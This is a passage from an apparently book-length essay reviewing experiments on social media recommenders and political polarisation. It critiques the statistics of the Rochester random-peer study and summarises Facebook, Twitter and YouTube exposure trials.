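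Follow-back rates differ from acceptance rates for suggestions because a notification that someone has followed you invites you to follow them back, which probably raises all the rates. The accounts were also openly political, had very little else on their profiles, and followed people who were active in politics. *Who Follows Whom* looked at existing ties among a much broader group of users and found that party mattered less than geography, age and race. A stranger who votes differently but rarely mentions it would probably face a smaller penalty than these accounts did. It is hard to say how much smaller, because existing ties also reflect whom people had the chance to meet.

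### What people pick from a mixed offer

People also don't choose evenly among those who agree with them. Goldenberg, Abruzzo and colleagues proposed in *Homophily and acrophily as drivers of political segregation* (2023) that people are also drawn to those on their own side with more extreme views, a tendency they call acrophily, and tested this in four studies with 1,235 people.

In three of the studies, participants looked at pictures of police brutality against Black demonstrators and rated how negative the pictures made them feel. They then saw six other people's ratings and comments, and many chose three of those people to remove from the next round. Someone who cared only about similarity would keep the three people whose ratings were closest to their own, whether higher or lower. Liberals instead tended to keep a more outraged group than this, and conservatives a less outraged one.

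The fourth study was closer to a suggestion list. Participants rated their support for policies on gun control, the military budget, affirmative action and hunting from 1 to 7. They then saw seven people, whose ratings covered the whole scale, and chose one to keep. They tended to choose someone slightly more extreme than themselves, but the average difference was only 0.12. The difference doubled when the researchers excluded answers of 1 and 7, which leave no room for a more extreme choice.

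One likely reason is that people see extreme views as typical of their side. In the third study, the person liberals picked as most typical of their group was on average 8 points more outraged than they were, on a 100-point scale. The person conservatives picked was on average 4.5 points less outraged than they were. Participants who saw more extreme people as typical also tended to choose more extreme people.

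These participants knew little about each other beyond their answers to one question, so that answer mattered more than it would on a real profile. Zimmerman, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Attraction to politically extreme users on social media*, found the same tendency in a survey experiment with 388 people and in 3.9 million retweet ties on Twitter. It was stronger among conservatives on Twitter and was associated with greater hostility towards the other side. A random list might therefore contain both moderate and extreme allies, and the user would add more of the extreme ones. This could increase the user's opinion distance without exposing them to anyone on the other side.

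A politically balanced set of contacts doesn't guarantee that information passes between the two sides. *Directionality of information flow and echoes without chambers* (Kim, 2019) gave each of 432 Americans 12 neighbours, six Democrats and six Republicans. The neighbours were programs, but participants thought they were people. Over six minutes, the neighbours sent each participant 12 articles, drawn at random from 42 on American social and political issues. Participants had to pass each article they opened to one neighbour, and expected a bonus if the neighbour accepted it and a penalty if not.

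When each side sent six articles, participants passed 57.1 per cent of them to their own side, which is fairly close to an even split. When their own side sent 11 of the 12, they passed 66.2 per cent to it. In the balanced version, participants passed 76 per cent of the articles from their own side back to that side. For the total to be 57.1 per cent, they must have sent fewer than 40 per cent of the other side's articles to their own side. Most articles therefore went back to the side they came from, even though chance had decided which side sent them.

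The bonus probably encouraged this, because the sender's party was an obvious clue to who would accept an article. Ordinary users can also ignore an article or repost it to all their followers. Kim's result is therefore better evidence that party guides people's sharing than of how much information crosses between sides on a real platform.

*Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) describes a much larger test, which shows how much people's choices can differ from what they are offered. In January 2022, the researchers worked with WeChat to assign 2.1 million users at random to three versions of its "Top Stories" channel for two weeks. One version showed articles chosen by an algorithm. The other two showed articles that friends had shared, one with the friends' names and one without. An article counted as novel if the user hadn't clicked on its topic, one of 60, in the previous month.

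Articles from friends were about 1.3 per cent more likely than the algorithm's to be on a new topic. But among the articles that users clicked on, the algorithm's were 2.8 per cent more likely to be novel than friends' articles shown without names. Showing the friends' names raised novelty by only 0.7 per cent. In all three versions, the odds of a click were about half as high for a new topic as for one the user had read about before.

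The algorithm could choose, from a huge number of articles on unfamiliar topics, the ones a user was most likely to click on, while friends shared what they liked. That may be why the algorithm offered less novelty but users accepted more of it. If the same were true of suggested contacts, choosing carefully among unlike people would work better than choosing at random. But a football fan can read an article on an unfamiliar topic, such as cookery, without meeting an opposing view, and *Rooting for the same team* suggests that people accept opponents less readily than unfamiliar topics.

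### Replacing three suggestions in ten

People accept fewer suggestions from the other side, which limits how much random suggestions can widen the range of views they encounter. Suppose a platform gives a user ten suggestions a week, 95 per cent of them from the user's own side. The user accepts 15 per cent of the own-side suggestions and 5 per cent of the others, close to the rates implied by Mosleh and colleagues' experiment. The platform then replaces some suggestions with random picks from a pool that is 60 per cent own-side and 40 per cent other-side.

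With the original list, the user sees on average 9.5 allies and 0.5 opponents, and accepts 1.425 allies and 0.025 opponents, so opponents are 1.7 per cent of new contacts. With three random picks, the user sees on average 8.45 allies and 1.55 opponents, and accepts 1.2675 allies and 0.0775 opponents.

| Suggestions | Opponents offered, of ten | People accepted, of ten | Opponents among new contacts | Opponents on follow list after a year |
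|---|---|---|---|---|
| All similarity-based | 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| Three random | 1.55 | 1.35 | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| All random | 4 | 1.10 | 18% | 9.8% |

The last column assumes that the user starts with 100 contacts, five of them opponents, and never unfollows anyone. Similarity-based suggestions reduce the opponents' share from 5 to 3.6 per cent. Making three of the ten weekly suggestions random brings in about four opponents over the year instead of one, just enough to keep their share from falling. It also cuts the number of suggestions the user accepts by about 7 per cent, which a platform might tolerate. Making all ten random cuts that number by 24 per cent.

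Even with an entirely random list, 18 per cent of the user's new contacts are opponents, less than half of opponents' share of the pool. To raise this to 40 per cent, two thirds of the suggestions would have to be opponents, and the user would accept about 43 per cent fewer people than with the original list. A platform would need to know people's views to suggest that many opponents.

The example probably overstates how well random suggestion works, because it assumes that people accept a random ally as readily as one with shared contacts and interests. If the user accepted random people on both sides at a third of these rates, three random picks would make opponents only 3.3 per cent of new contacts, and the user would accept 22 per cent fewer people. The makeup of the pool matters about as much. With the original rates and a pool that is 80 per cent allies, three random picks would make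 opponents 3.4 per cent of new contacts.

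## An experiment with random peer suggestions

Follow-back experiments show which strangers people prefer, but not what happens when a recommender suggests people at random. In *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks*, Proma, Baten and colleagues (2024) at the University of Rochester tested this on a small social network they built. They compared 82 people whose network suggested similar people with 81 whose network suggested people at random.

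The July 2024 preprint gives the full formulas and results. The study later appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*, a journal about computing and emotion. *Your social media feed is built to agree with you*, a University of Rochester news article about the journal version, also reports 163 participants.

### How a round worked

The team used Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, to hire people in the US who could log in at a set time for the live experiment. They took part in ten batches of about 16 people, with five batches using each recommender. Each session lasted about an hour and paid $15.

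Each session had five rounds, each with a new statement about spending money to limit climate change. Both groups got the same statements, which the team based on real tweets and a dataset for checking climate claims.

In each round, participants first rated a statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) and wrote a short reason. They then read the ratings and reasons of three other people, called peers, and rated the statement again. The screen displayed their first rating, but they had to click on the scale again even to keep it. They also picked an explanation from a list for changing or keeping their rating.

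In the last stage, participants saw six people's answers, including the three they had just read. They liked or disliked each answer and chose three people to follow, whose answers they wanted to read in the next round.

### What each group saw

The two groups differed in whose answers they read before rating again and in whom they could follow:

| | Similar group | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| Read before re-rating, round 1 | Three people with similar ratings | Three random people |
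| Read before re-rating, rounds 2–5 | The three people they had followed | One person they had followed, and two random people they hadn't |
| Could follow, round 1 | Those three, plus three more with similar ratings | Those three, plus three more random people |
| Could follow, rounds 2–5 | The three they were following, plus the three with the most similar answers | The three they were following, the two random people they had just read, and one new random person |

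So the random group's network differed from the similar group's in two ways. It suggested random people, and it overrode two of each participant's three choices about whom to read. A platform that put random people under "Who to follow" would be doing only the first. If the random group had changed its ratings much more than the similar group, the experiment could not have shown which difference was responsible.

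*Understanding the Rigidity of Beliefs in Temporal Social Networks* (Proma, 2023), an earlier plan for the experiment, proposed three groups that would have separated the effect of suggestions from the effect of reading opposing views. One group would see only similar people. Another would get suggestions of both similar and opposing people, and would then read whomever they chose to follow. The third would read opposing views before re-rating, whether or not they had chosen those people. Proma expected suggestions alone to make people slightly more willing to change their ratings, and the imposed views to have a larger effect. The two-group experiment can't test this sensible prediction.

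The two random peers are drawn from people the participant hadn't followed. This also makes opponents more likely to be picked, as it did in Nadia's neighbourhood, because each batch is so small. Suppose a batch has 12 people who support climate spending and 4 who don't. If a supporter follows three other supporters, opponents make up a third of the people left to draw from, compared with 27 per cent of the other 15 people in the batch.

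After the first round, participants in the random group already followed half of the six people they were offered, so the experiment didn't test whom people pick from an entirely random list. The setup is realistic, since users of real platforms keep their existing contacts when new suggestions arrive.

Proma and colleagues checked that the two versions worked as intended by correlating each participant's first rating with the average rating of the people they saw. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For the six people offered to each participant, the correlation was 0.75 in the similar group and 0.31 in the random group. It was lower for the three people whose answers participants read before re-rating, at 0.42 in the similar group and 0.18 in the random group.

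The similar group's lower figure probably results from the changing statements. Participants chose whom to follow after seeing other people's answers to one statement, then read what the same people thought of the next. Someone who agrees with you about a carbon tax may disagree about flood defences. The similar group therefore read more varied opinions than its name suggests, which makes it a fairly mild echo chamber.

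### Whom people followed

Proma and colleagues measured belief network distance, their term for the opinion distance defined earlier. They used the participant's second rating because it was more current, and the other people's first ratings because those were the ones shown on the screen.

| Average opinion distance | Similar group | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| People they followed | 1.20 | 1.55 |
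| People they saw but didn't follow | 1.23 | 2.10 |
| All six people on offer (calculated) | 1.21 | 1.82 |

People in the random group followed others whose views were about 0.35 points further from their own on the seven-point scale. That is roughly what would happen if one of the three people each participant followed were one point further away. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Proma and colleagues report a p-value of about one in a million, which means the difference is nearly five standard errors from zero. Their test may not account for each person making the choice five times, but even if the true standard error were 50% larger, the difference would still be more than three standard errors from zero.

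The last row of the table assumes that everyone followed three of the six people, so that each half counts equally. On that assumption, random suggestions raised the average distance on offer by about 0.61 and the average distance followed by 0.35. So 57 per cent of the added variety carried over into the people participants followed, and their own choices removed the rest.

The preprint is inconsistent about whether participants had to follow three people or could follow fewer. If they followed only two on average, the people they rejected would get more weight in the calculation, the added variety on offer would be about 0.70, and half of it would have carried over. The estimate is not very sensitive to this number.

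The random group also preferred people who agreed with them. The people they followed were 0.55 points closer to their own views than the people they passed over. In the similar group this gap was only 0.02, because the recommender had already removed most of the people participants might have rejected for their views.

Participants in both groups also tended to follow people whose written reasons resembled their own. The team measured resemblance with cosine similarity, which is higher for more similar texts. In the similar group, the average score was 0.42 for people the participants followed and 0.38 for people they didn't. In the random group, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40. The difference was about the same size in both groups, so the random recommender did not weaken the preference.

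The random group's scores were also a little higher overall, which is odd because that group was supposed to see more varied opinions. Proma and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups, but most researchers would call their p-values of 0.012 and 0.009 significant. The higher scores may be due to length, since the random group wrote 28 words per reason on average and the similar group 23, and longer texts about the same subject tend to share more of their content.

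A greater opinion distance doesn't necessarily mean following people who disagree. A participant who rates a statement 5 and follows people at 6, 4 and 3 has an opinion distance of 1.33, above the similar group's average, but none of those people disagrees with the statement. The preprint reports average distances but not the share of followed people on the other side of the scale's midpoint, so it's unclear how much of the extra 0.35 came from disagreement and how much from differences in strength of agreement.

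### How often people changed their ratings

Most people kept their first rating. The similar group revised 22.9 per cent of its ratings and the random group 27.4 per cent, a difference that Proma and colleagues found was not significant. Most revisions were small, and their spread was similar in the two groups.

The percentages fit 91 revisions out of 398 ratings in the similar group and 110 out of 402 in the random group. The share of people who gave their peers as the reason for revising supports those counts. It was 47.25 per cent in the similar group and 50.91 per cent in the random group, which match 43 out of 91 and 56 out of 110 when rounded.

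The gap between the groups is 4.5 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.229 × 0.771 / 398 + 0.274 × 0.726 / 402) = 0.031

so a rough 95 per cent interval runs from −1.5 to +10.5 points. The result is compatible with random peers making people slightly less likely to revise, and also with them raising the number of revisions by almost half.

The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats 800 ratings as if they came from 800 people. Each participant gave about five ratings, and a person who revises once is probably more likely to revise again. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.2, a modest value, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the interval would run from about −3.5 to +12.5 points.

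Everyone in a batch used the same version of the network and read each other's answers, so one persuasive writer could affect several people's ratings. There were also only five batches of each kind. Distinguishing a small real effect from no effect would take a far larger trial.

The experiment therefore can't rule out that random peers affect people's opinions. If they changed how often people revised their ratings, the study was too small to detect it. The groups' average first ratings over the five rounds were also similar, at 3.89 and 3.93. Participants gave those ratings before seeing any peers' answers to the new statement, so the ratings could have reflected a general shift in attitude during the hour.

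One difference in the second stage was statistically significant. The similar group chose the explanation "I did not change my mind" 83.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75.9 per cent in the random group. Proma and colleagues see this as some indication that people who meet a wider range of views are more aware of when their own views change. But part of the gap arises because the random group kept its ratings a little less often. The p-value of 0.005 is also what you get by treating every answer as independent, so it overstates the evidence.

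### Whether peers' views caused the changes

Proma and colleagues' main evidence that peers influenced people is a correlation between the gap (the peers' average rating minus the participant's first rating) and the revision (the participant's second rating minus their first). If people move towards their peers, people whose peers gave higher ratings than they did should revise upwards, and those whose peers gave lower ratings should revise downwards.

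The correlation between the gap and the revisions was 0.34 in the similar group and 0.31 in the random group. In each group, the gap accounts for about a tenth of the variation in revisions. Proma and colleagues conclude that peers influence people whether or not their opinions are similar.

The gap and the revision both subtract the same first rating, which can produce a correlation even if nobody pays attention to their peers. Lena, an invented participant, thinks a statement deserves about a 4, but her clicks vary a little. Her peers average 4. If she clicks 3 and then 4, her gap and revision are both +1. If she clicks 5 and then 4, both are −1. She seems to follow her peers perfectly, though she hasn't read what they wrote.

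The same thing in symbols, where T is a person's settled view, w₁ and w₂ are the chance variations in the two clicks, and S is the peers' average:

gap = S − (T + w₁)

revision = (T + w₂) − (T + w₁) = w₂ − w₁

The term w₁ enters both lines with a minus sign, so the gap and the revision tend to rise and fall together. If S is unrelated to the person's own view and everyone rates afresh, the correlation is

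(standard deviation of w) / (√2 × standard deviation of the gap)

Suppose the clicks have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and the gap has one of 2. The correlation is then 0.7 / 2.83, or 0.25, even with no influence. If only a quarter of people give a new rating and the rest repeat their first answer, as in this experiment, the correlation halves to about 0.12. Variation in clicks would then explain over a third of the correlation that Proma and colleagues found.

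The ends of the scale have a similar effect. Someone who starts at 6 can only revise downwards, and the average of three peers can't be above 6. Even people who picked a new number at random would tend to move in the direction of their peers.

Proma and colleagues also looked only at the ratings that people did revise. There the correlation was 0.62 in both groups, which they call a stronger indication of influence. But leaving out the unchanged ratings raises the correlation automatically. If the decision to revise has nothing to do with the gap, and a quarter of people revise, removing the other three quarters should double the correlation. It went from 0.31 to 0.62 in the random group and from 0.34 to 0.62 in the similar group, about what this arithmetic predicts. (The preprint also prints the same p-values for both sets of correlations, although they rest on very different numbers of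 ratings, so at least one set must be a slip.)

The peers probably still had some influence. The clicks would have to vary by about 1.75 points to produce the whole correlation of 0.31 in the example, and people's opinions about climate spending are surely steadier than that. About half of those who revised also said that their peers were the reason. But the correlations don't show how much influence there was, or whether similar and dissimilar peers had the same amount.

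A better analysis would keep the first rating out of the measure of peers' views and would use only the peers whom the network picked by chance:

second rating = a + b × first rating + c × (average rating of the randomly drawn peers − average rating of everyone the network could have drawn)

Chance alone decides whether Lena's random peers are above or below the pool average, so this difference can't depend on her clicks. The coefficient c therefore measures influence. If c were 0.1, reading peers who are one point higher would raise a person's second rating by 0.1 points on average. For someone like Lena, who ignores her peers, c would be 0.

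This analysis works for the random group, which read responses from two randomly drawn peers in most rounds and three in the first. It doesn't work well for the similar group, because the people Lena chooses to follow probably think as she does. Their average therefore partly reveals her settled view, and if she misclicked and then returned to that view, the change would look like influence. The analysis needs only the existing ratings, and it should account for repeated answers and batches.

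A simple check would be to recalculate the original correlation using people in the same batch whose answers the participant hadn't read. If the new correlation were nearly as high, influence would not explain most of the original one. A group that re-rated the statements without seeing anyone's answers would be a more direct test, but the experiment didn't include one.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) later used the same measure to study whether language models can stand in for people in simulations. Its data came from 341 people who had gone through the same three stages with statements on immigration and on oil and fuel. The correlation for these people was about 0.32, close to the climate experiment's, which is some evidence that the number is stable across topics. But the calculation again subtracts the first rating from both sides of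 the correlation, so it has the same problem.

They then gave 12 language models the participants' demographic and personality details and put the models through the same stages. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models than for people, and the researchers conclude that the models conform more. This may well be right, but the models ran at a setting that makes their answers more varied, and more variation between the first and second answers would raise the correlation without extra conformity. All 12 were open models, much weaker than the best current ones. The study is still a reason to test language models against people before using them as users in simulations of recommenders.

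The later study also defines opinion distance differently. It averages the ratings of the people a participant follows, then takes the gap between that average and the participant's first rating. A person at 2 who follows one person at 0 and another at 4 has a distance of 2 under the earlier definition and 0 under the later one. The later study's figure for people, 0.95, can't be compared with the climate experiment's 1.20 and 1.55, both because the definition changed and because the 0.95 comes from a five-point scale.

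### "More open to differing views"

In the university's article, Proma says that with more randomisation the "feedback loop weakens" and users "become more open to differing views". In its announcement *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, the research group ROC HCI makes the same two claims. The preprint's abstract is more cautiously worded, describing a "slightly higher variety" of peers and possible benefits "in some cases".

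The data support the abstract. People whose recommender offered more varied opinions followed people with more varied opinions. But this could happen without anyone becoming more open to other views, because whom people follow depends on the suggestions they get as well as on their taste.

Suppose Lena rates a statement 5 and always follows the three people whose ratings are closest to hers. The similarity-based recommender offers her people at 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 6. She follows the three at 5, so her opinion distance is 0. The random recommender offers her people at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. She follows those at 5, 6 and 4, so her opinion distance is 0.67. Her opinion distance is higher because her list is more varied, even though her attitude to people who disagree with her hasn't changed.

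To test for openness, the experiment could have offered both groups the same six people after the last round and compared whom they followed. If the random group had picked more distant people, its members would have become more open, at least for that hour. The experiment's limited evidence on taste suggests no change, since both groups had about the same preference for people with similar reasons.

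The random group may also have chosen less carefully. Before re-rating in the next round, its members read the answers of only one of the three people they had followed, and someone who noticed this might have stopped thinking hard about whom to follow. That would raise the average distance between members and the people they followed, even if they had no new interest in other views.

The claim about the feedback loop is harder to support. It would require showing that the similar group's lists narrowed from round to round and that the random group's narrowed less. The preprint gives averages over all five rounds and doesn't show how the lists changed between rounds. The 2023 plan included a prediction that polarisation would emerge in the similar group after a few rounds, so a round-by-round comparison of the groups would be worth publishing if the data allow it.

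Proma and colleagues go further in their discussion, saying that networks promoting similar content can increase belief rigidity, their term for how unlikely people are to change their minds. The experiment gives no direct support for this. The similar group revised its ratings slightly less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment didn't measure how rigid people's beliefs were outside it.

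### How far the results apply

The participants had never met, and they saw each other's ratings and reasons but no names, photographs, party labels or follower counts. Proma and colleagues list this anonymity as a limitation because such details affect whom people trust. The details probably also matter a great deal for whom people follow. In the Brazilian follow-back experiment, an account that showed support for the opposing candidate did badly even when it supported the same football club as the user. It is easier to follow a stranger who thinks a carbon tax is a waste of money when you know nothing else about them.

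Participants also had to choose someone to follow in every round, and following someone took only a few minutes of reading. Users of a real platform can ignore every suggestion, and most do. The finding that about half of the added variety carried over therefore applies to people who were already choosing someone. It doesn't show whether a user would accept a random suggestion and keep following that person.

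Most participants agreed on the topic. The average first rating was 3.9 on a scale with a midpoint of 3, and Proma and colleagues note that this matches general opinion in the US. Random suggestions therefore affect supporters and opponents differently. In the invented batch with 12 supporters and 4 opponents, a supporter who reads three random people in the first round has a 36 per cent chance of reading only supporters. An opponent has a 48 per cent chance of reading only supporters, and so of meeting nobody who agrees with them.

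The small batches also limited how well the similarity-based recommender could match people. In a batch with only four opponents, each opponent gets six suggestions in the first round, so at least three of them will be supporters. A real platform could find thousands of people who agree with almost anyone, so the gap between similarity-based and random suggestions might be wider there than in the experiment.

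Proma and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with health, vaccines or gun control as the topic, which would require few changes to the software. They warn that the results depend on who happened to be in each batch, and that 163 people, all in the US, is a moderate sample. They defend its size by saying it's hard to recruit people for an hour-long study in which everyone must be online at once. That is a fair defence, and they would have learned less about how people choose from a larger study with a simpler task.

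The experiment separated reading, rating and following into stages, whereas users of a platform do all of these at once and can also reply to each other. Separate stages make the results easier to interpret, but they also guarantee that participants see what the recommender picks. The experiment had no feed ranker to hide posts by dissimilar people whom participants had followed, as one hid most of the butcher's posts from Nadia.

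Finally, the whole experiment took place within an hour. Participants could follow someone for only a few rounds, and the preprint has no follow-up survey. Proma and colleagues want a longer study, partly because they expect beliefs to shift in small steps that might add up. Trials that changed what people saw on real platforms for weeks are better evidence on whether such small shifts add up.

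## Whether wider exposure changes opinions

The Rochester experiment was too small to show whether random peers make people revise their opinions more often. Other researchers have run larger trials that changed what thousands of people saw, some for months on real platforms. These trials added sources from the other side, cut like-minded ones, or selected posts by their tone, but none suggested random people. They therefore help show whether people change their minds after seeing other views.

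### Opinion, feeling and accuracy

Studies of polarisation measure at least three things: people's opinions on an issue (such as Nadia's rating of the street closure), their feelings towards the other side, and the accuracy of their factual beliefs.

Suppose Nadia's feed ranker starts showing her everything the butcher writes about deliveries. She has assumed that one in ten of the street's shoppers come by car, and he cites a count that found four in ten. She might accept his figure and still want the street closed, because she cares more about air quality. She might also think better of him for arguing politely, or worse of him for arguing at all. A researcher who asked her only to rate the closure would miss these changes.

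Researchers usually measure feeling with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is the gap between the two ratings. If Nadia gives supporters of the closure 80 and opponents 30, the gap is 50 degrees. It shrinks to 45 if she warms to opponents by 5 degrees or cools towards her own side by 5, though the second change is less clearly an improvement.

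Most effects in these trials are a few hundredths of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the population past about 1 per cent of people.

### Adding sources from the other side

Some researchers fear that exposure to opposing views backfires, pushing people further the other way. The best-known evidence comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot, an automated account, for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side. The researchers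 didn't tell participants in advance what the bot would retweet. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets, which showed who was reading them.

The researchers measured opinion with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who were offered the liberal bot ended the month 0.12 points more conservative than those who weren't. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.21, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Democrats who were offered the conservative bot ended 0.02 points more liberal, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

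Bail and colleagues also estimate a shift of 0.60 points for the Republicans who answered every question about the tweets correctly. The usual method divides the effect of the offer by the share of people who complied, on the assumption that the offer didn't affect anyone else. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans in the bot group (17 per cent) answered everything correctly, and 0.12 / 0.17 is about 0.7, not far from the published figure. But another 121 (38 per cent) answered some of the questions correctly, so they had evidently read some of the tweets. The estimate for them is 0.31, which is what you get by dividing 0.12 by 0.38, as if they accounted for the whole shift. The two groups don't overlap, so the two estimates can't both be right. The safer estimates are 0.12 for everyone who received the offer and 0.19 for everyone who followed the bot.

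The evidence that Republicans react differently from Democrats is also weaker than it looks. The two parties' shifts differ by 0.10 points, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference is borderline statistically significant.

Bail and colleagues couldn't establish why the Republicans moved. The bot brought more politics into their feeds as well as more disagreement, and it retweeted only prominent people and organisations, which are more polarised than ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues warn against generalising the results to people who don't use Twitter, or who would ignore such messages unless paid to read them.

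Earlier claims of backfire mostly came from survey experiments that corrected factual errors, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Bail and colleagues note that two later studies failed to reproduce those findings. That doesn't refute Bail and colleagues' own result, which concerns policy opinions after a month of messages. A Facebook experiment is a more relevant challenge, because opposing news had a different effect there. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the two experiments and notes that the Facebook one used news outlets.

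For the experiment in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) recruited 37,494 American Facebook users through adverts in February and March 2018. Levy invited one group to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*, and another to subscribe to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*. A control group got no offer. Subscribing took one click on an ordinary "Like Page" button, and nobody was paid to do it. About half the people in each invited group subscribed to at least one outlet. Two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey.

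Affective polarisation was slightly lower, by 0.03 standard deviations, among people offered outlets from the other side than among people offered outlets from their own, and the thermometer gap was 0.58 degrees smaller. For people who subscribed because of the offer, Levy estimates differences of 0.06 standard deviations and 0.96 degrees. Comparing these two groups can't by itself show whether opposing news reduced hostility or like-minded news increased it. A comparison with the control group suggests that opposing news reduced it, but Levy treats this result cautiously because people in the control group were more likely to complete the second survey.

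Political opinions did not change detectably in either direction, even though participants read some of the news on the websites of the outlets they had been offered, including outlets on the other political side. In the two weeks after the offer, the difference in slant between the news sites visited by the liberal-offer and conservative-offer groups was 14 per cent of the usual difference between liberals and conservatives.

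Facebook's feed ranker reduced people's exposure to opposing outlets they had subscribed to. They saw substantially fewer posts from these outlets than people who subscribed to like-minded outlets saw from theirs. Levy thinks this is probably because the ranker personalises the feed from past behaviour and perceived interests. Nadia's ranker did the same to the butcher's posts, and a platform that suggested more varied people without changing its ranker should expect the same effect.

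*Me, My Echo Chamber, and I* (Gillani, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) reports a much smaller trial, run in 2017, that tested suggestions of people to follow. A tool showed 93 politically active Twitter users a map of a network of election tweeters and their own place in it. For 35 of them, the tool also recommended up to five accounts with opposing politics and displayed how much each would raise the user's "diversity score". A week later, this group had more politically diverse connections, but there was no effect on the political leaning of the links that participants shared. The participants were volunteers, about 7 per cent of the 1,273 people invited, so the trial is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would accept such suggestions.

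### Showing less from one's own side

A platform can also widen what people see by showing them less from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what adult Facebook users in the US saw in the summer of 2020. A source counted as like-minded if Facebook's classifier put it on the same political side as the user, whether or not its posts were political. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from cross-cutting ones. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Politics made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw, and news 6.7 per cent.

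They then ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting users from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election. For half of them, chosen at random, Facebook moved everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed:

| Share of content seen | Unchanged feed | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
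| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Only about two fifths of the space this freed went to cross-cutting sources, and the rest went to sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting. Similarly, "Who to follow" seems to have balanced the Republican audit accounts mainly with neutral ones.

Users partly compensated for the change. They interacted less with like-minded posts overall because they saw fewer, but they were more likely to like, comment on or share each one they saw. They interacted more with cross-cutting posts in total, but less often per post.

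Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's ideology was and whether their opinions on issues matched their party's. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and they could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. They also tested for effects within subgroups, such as conservatives or people who started with a very like-minded feed, and none of the 272 estimates was significant after correcting for the number of tests. If seeing more of the other side commonly pushed conservatives to the right, some sign of it should have appeared here, unless that effect requires concentrated political content like the posts from Bail's bots.

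The experiment lasted three months, so it can't show the effects of seeing like-minded content for years. Nyhan and colleagues also reduced such content rather than increasing it, for ethical reasons. Increasing it could still make people more polarised, even if reducing it doesn't make them less polarised.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did test a more slanted selection in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a copy of YouTube that they built. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations, for up to five videos in all. In the slanted version, three of the recommendations took the same side as the video just watched and one took the other side, while the balanced version had two of each. The videos and the links between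 them came from YouTube. The four experiments recruited 8,883 people in total.

The recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals shown slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals shown balanced ones, and the corresponding difference for conservatives was 12 points. Participants' own taste also mattered, since every group of liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by picking at random.

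Opinions hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the researchers could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. They found two effects, both in one of the experiments on the minimum wage. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who started with a conservative video and got slanted recommendations ended 0.05 more conservative. An earlier experiment on the same topic with a different sample found neither effect. The recommendations had almost no effect on feelings towards the other party or trust in the media.

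The first video had a clearer effect on moderates. When the recommendations were slanted, those who started with a conservative video ended slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The first video made no detectable difference when the recommendations were balanced. This may be a modest argument for a mixed selection, which seems to have let people correct for the first video's influence.

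The fourth experiment addressed the concern that recommenders lead people to ever more extreme videos. Each participant watched a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme. Watching increasingly extreme videos had no effect on participants' opinions.

People in these experiments watched for an average of 23 minutes, compared with a median of 101 seconds in the similar studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed. Even 23 minutes is very short compared with years of using YouTube, and the researchers don't rule out a cumulative effect or an effect on a small, susceptible group.

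### Choosing posts by their tone

Posts from the other side can be informative, friendly or abusive, and an algorithm that selects for engagement favors some kinds over others. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with a chronological selection. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other side (by 0.24), and readers said they made them feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

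*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only the hostile part of the feed. The 1,256 participants, recruited in the summer of 2024, were US users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds contained some politics. They installed a browser extension that reordered their "For you" feed. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts that showed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

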